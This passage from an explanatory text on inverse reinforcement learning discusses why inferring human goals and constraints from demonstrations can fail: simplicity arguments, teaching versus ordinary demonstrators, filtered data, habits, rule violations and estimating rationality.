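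Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the true pair would be the shortest in some contrived languages. Their claim that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones is also only a conjecture. They argue that the true pair must specify the size of each human bias, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. But if people do plan to achieve goals, the shortest description of their behavior may include those goals, and the true pair could then be about as short as the absurd ones. Even then, simplicity would not clearly favor the true pair, and its negative would still be about equally simple.

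Physicists manage to separate laws from initial conditions, even though a trivial law and "initial conditions" that list everything that ever happens would also describe the history of the universe. This might seem to show that the argument proves too much. But while a different split that makes the same predictions may not matter in physics, it matters a great deal for a machine that is supposed to give people what they want, because pursuing the negated reward would make it do the opposite.

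Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about people's goals or rationality that observation cannot supply. The maximum-entropy model with a positive β is one such assumption. Their argument shows that demonstrations alone cannot justify this assumption, but not that it is wrong.

### A demonstrator who teaches

People who know that a learner is watching may choose actions to be informative. In an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a robot knows it may walk on the pavement but doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass. If both are allowed, a person who is merely walking to a goal uses them equally often, while a person who wants to teach the robot always walks on the grass.

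If the robot starts out undecided and sees someone use the pavement, the probability that grass is allowed should fall to 1/3 if the person was merely walking, and to zero if the person was teaching. A robot that wrongly assumes teaching will therefore treat one ordinary walk as proof of a ban, while one that wrongly assumes ordinary behavior will infer too little from a teacher.

Milli and Dragan proved that when the person and the robot share the same payoff, a robot that wrongly assumes ordinary behavior does at least as well as one that wrongly expects teaching. The robot that assumes ordinary behavior is, by definition, the best partner for someone who behaves ordinarily, so a robot that expects teaching can do no better with that person. If the person instead teaches the robot that assumes ordinary behavior, the result is at least as good, because Milli and Dragan define teaching as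 behavior that does at least as well with that robot as ordinary behavior does.

They tested this with data from 60 people who moved through grids of colored tiles, some of which deducted points. Half the participants knew that another person would learn from their path and that they would earn a bonus based on that person's score. As expected, inference was worse when the robot assumed teaching but the participants were only doing the task than when it assumed they were only doing the task but they were teaching. Even with participants who were trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the one that didn't, although the difference was not significant.

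Part of the reason may be that the teaching model was the better description of only 70 percent of the people who were asked to teach. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell by about ten percentage points to 90 percent, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. This drop is too small to explain the whole result.

A model that predicts the demonstrator's actions better may not infer the demonstrator's goals better. Milli and Dragan give an example with two possible goals and nine observed actions, in which one model gives the actions four times the likelihood that the other does. Yet when we use the models to infer the goal behind each action, the better predictor gives the nine correct answers a joint probability of 12.5 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for the other. The better predictor gains its advantage on actions that reveal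 the goal under either model, and does worse on the ambiguous ones.

### Options missing for other reasons

Researchers often keep only successful demonstrations. Suppose a driver with β = 1 is free to take all three routes, but a researcher discards every trip with a two-minute delay, so the third route never appears in the data. After 100 remaining trips, a learner who knows the driver's rewards and β but not about the filtering would favor a ban on that route by about 12,500 to 1. Unlike the learner who had the wrong β, this one will never see a trip that corrects the mistake. A learner who knew about the filter would expect the same data with or without a ban, so it would correctly treat the trips as no evidence either way.

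Habits can have the same effect. A driver may never take the best route because they don't know it exists. After ten trips, the learner favors a ban on the route by 57,000 to 1, and if it considers only rewards, it concludes that the driver strongly dislikes the route. Both explanations are wrong, since the driver would gladly take the route if they knew about it. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues, who found that mistakes about which options a person is choosing between can be catastrophic.

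It helps to collect trips from several people. If a third of drivers don't know the best route, ten trips by one driver may easily mislead the learner. But the chance that none of five randomly chosen drivers knows it is only 0.4 percent, so two trips by each of them would be much better evidence. This doesn't help if the drivers share a habit, for example because they all use the same map.

### Demonstrations that break the constraint

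Experts sometimes break the rules. Scobee and Sastry's likelihood method discards any ban that a demonstration violates, so a single lapse makes it miss a real constraint. A learner can avoid this by allowing for errors, as Horning did with noisy strings. Suppose the third route is closed, but the driver takes it by mistake on one of 100 trips. A learner who knows that drivers break bans 1 percent of the time would still favor a ban by about 470 to 1, because a driver with β = 1 would take the route on about nine of those trips if it were open.

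Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well existing methods work when some demonstrations violate the constraint. In one of their environments, a simulated two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah earns rewards for covering distance and can run backward more easily than forward, but a constraint forbids it to go back too far. They trained an expert with access to the constraint, then made it take some random actions so that 20, 50 or 80 percent of its trajectories contained a violation. Each method had to learn the constraint from these trajectories and train a policy that obeyed it.

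As the share of violations rose, the new policies broke the constraint much more often and earned less reward before doing so. The two methods that train a classifier or similar network to separate the expert's trajectories from generated ones were especially vulnerable. A maximum-entropy method held up best, but its performance also dropped sharply when 80 percent of the trajectories contained violations.

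The methods were unreliable even when the demonstrations contained no violations. Policies from the maximum-entropy method still broke the constraint in 40 percent of test runs with Half-Cheetah and in 73 percent with a simulated pendulum. The experiment also used random actions to generate violations. Human drivers who speed do so for a reason, often in the same places, and a learner could more easily infer from such a pattern that speeding is allowed.

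### Estimating how the expert behaves

If the learner knows the rewards, it can estimate β instead of assuming it. In the opening example, the driver would take the first route on about nine of the ten trips and the second on about one. Under the maximum-entropy model, the ratio of these counts should be about e^β, so the learner would estimate β at about ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which is close to the true value and far from 0.

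A more careful learner would first watch the driver on a task where the rewards are known and every route is open. With a true β of 2, 100 such trips would typically determine β to within about 0.5. For any value in that range, ten later trips that avoid the third route favor a ban by at most about 1.5 to 1, so the learner would no longer wrongly infer a ban. The first 100 trips would also reveal a habit, such as never taking a route the learner knows to be open.

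Known rewards also let the learner see how a given reward leads to behavior, which is the information that Armstrong and Mindermann argue is missing. But the learner must still assume that the person makes decisions in the same way on the new task. This assumption can fail, for example if a driver is more careful on a test course than on the way home.

The evidence that better models of the demonstrator help is encouraging but limited. In simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality did. For instance, a short-sighted agent may take a small nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the two rewards are almost equally good. Hong and colleagues note that a learner who knows which bias a person has can sometimes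 infer the reward better than it could from an optimal expert.

Learning the bias itself is harder. According to Hong and colleagues, Siddharth Reddy and colleagues improved reward inference by also estimating what people believed about the effects of their actions. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn general biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.
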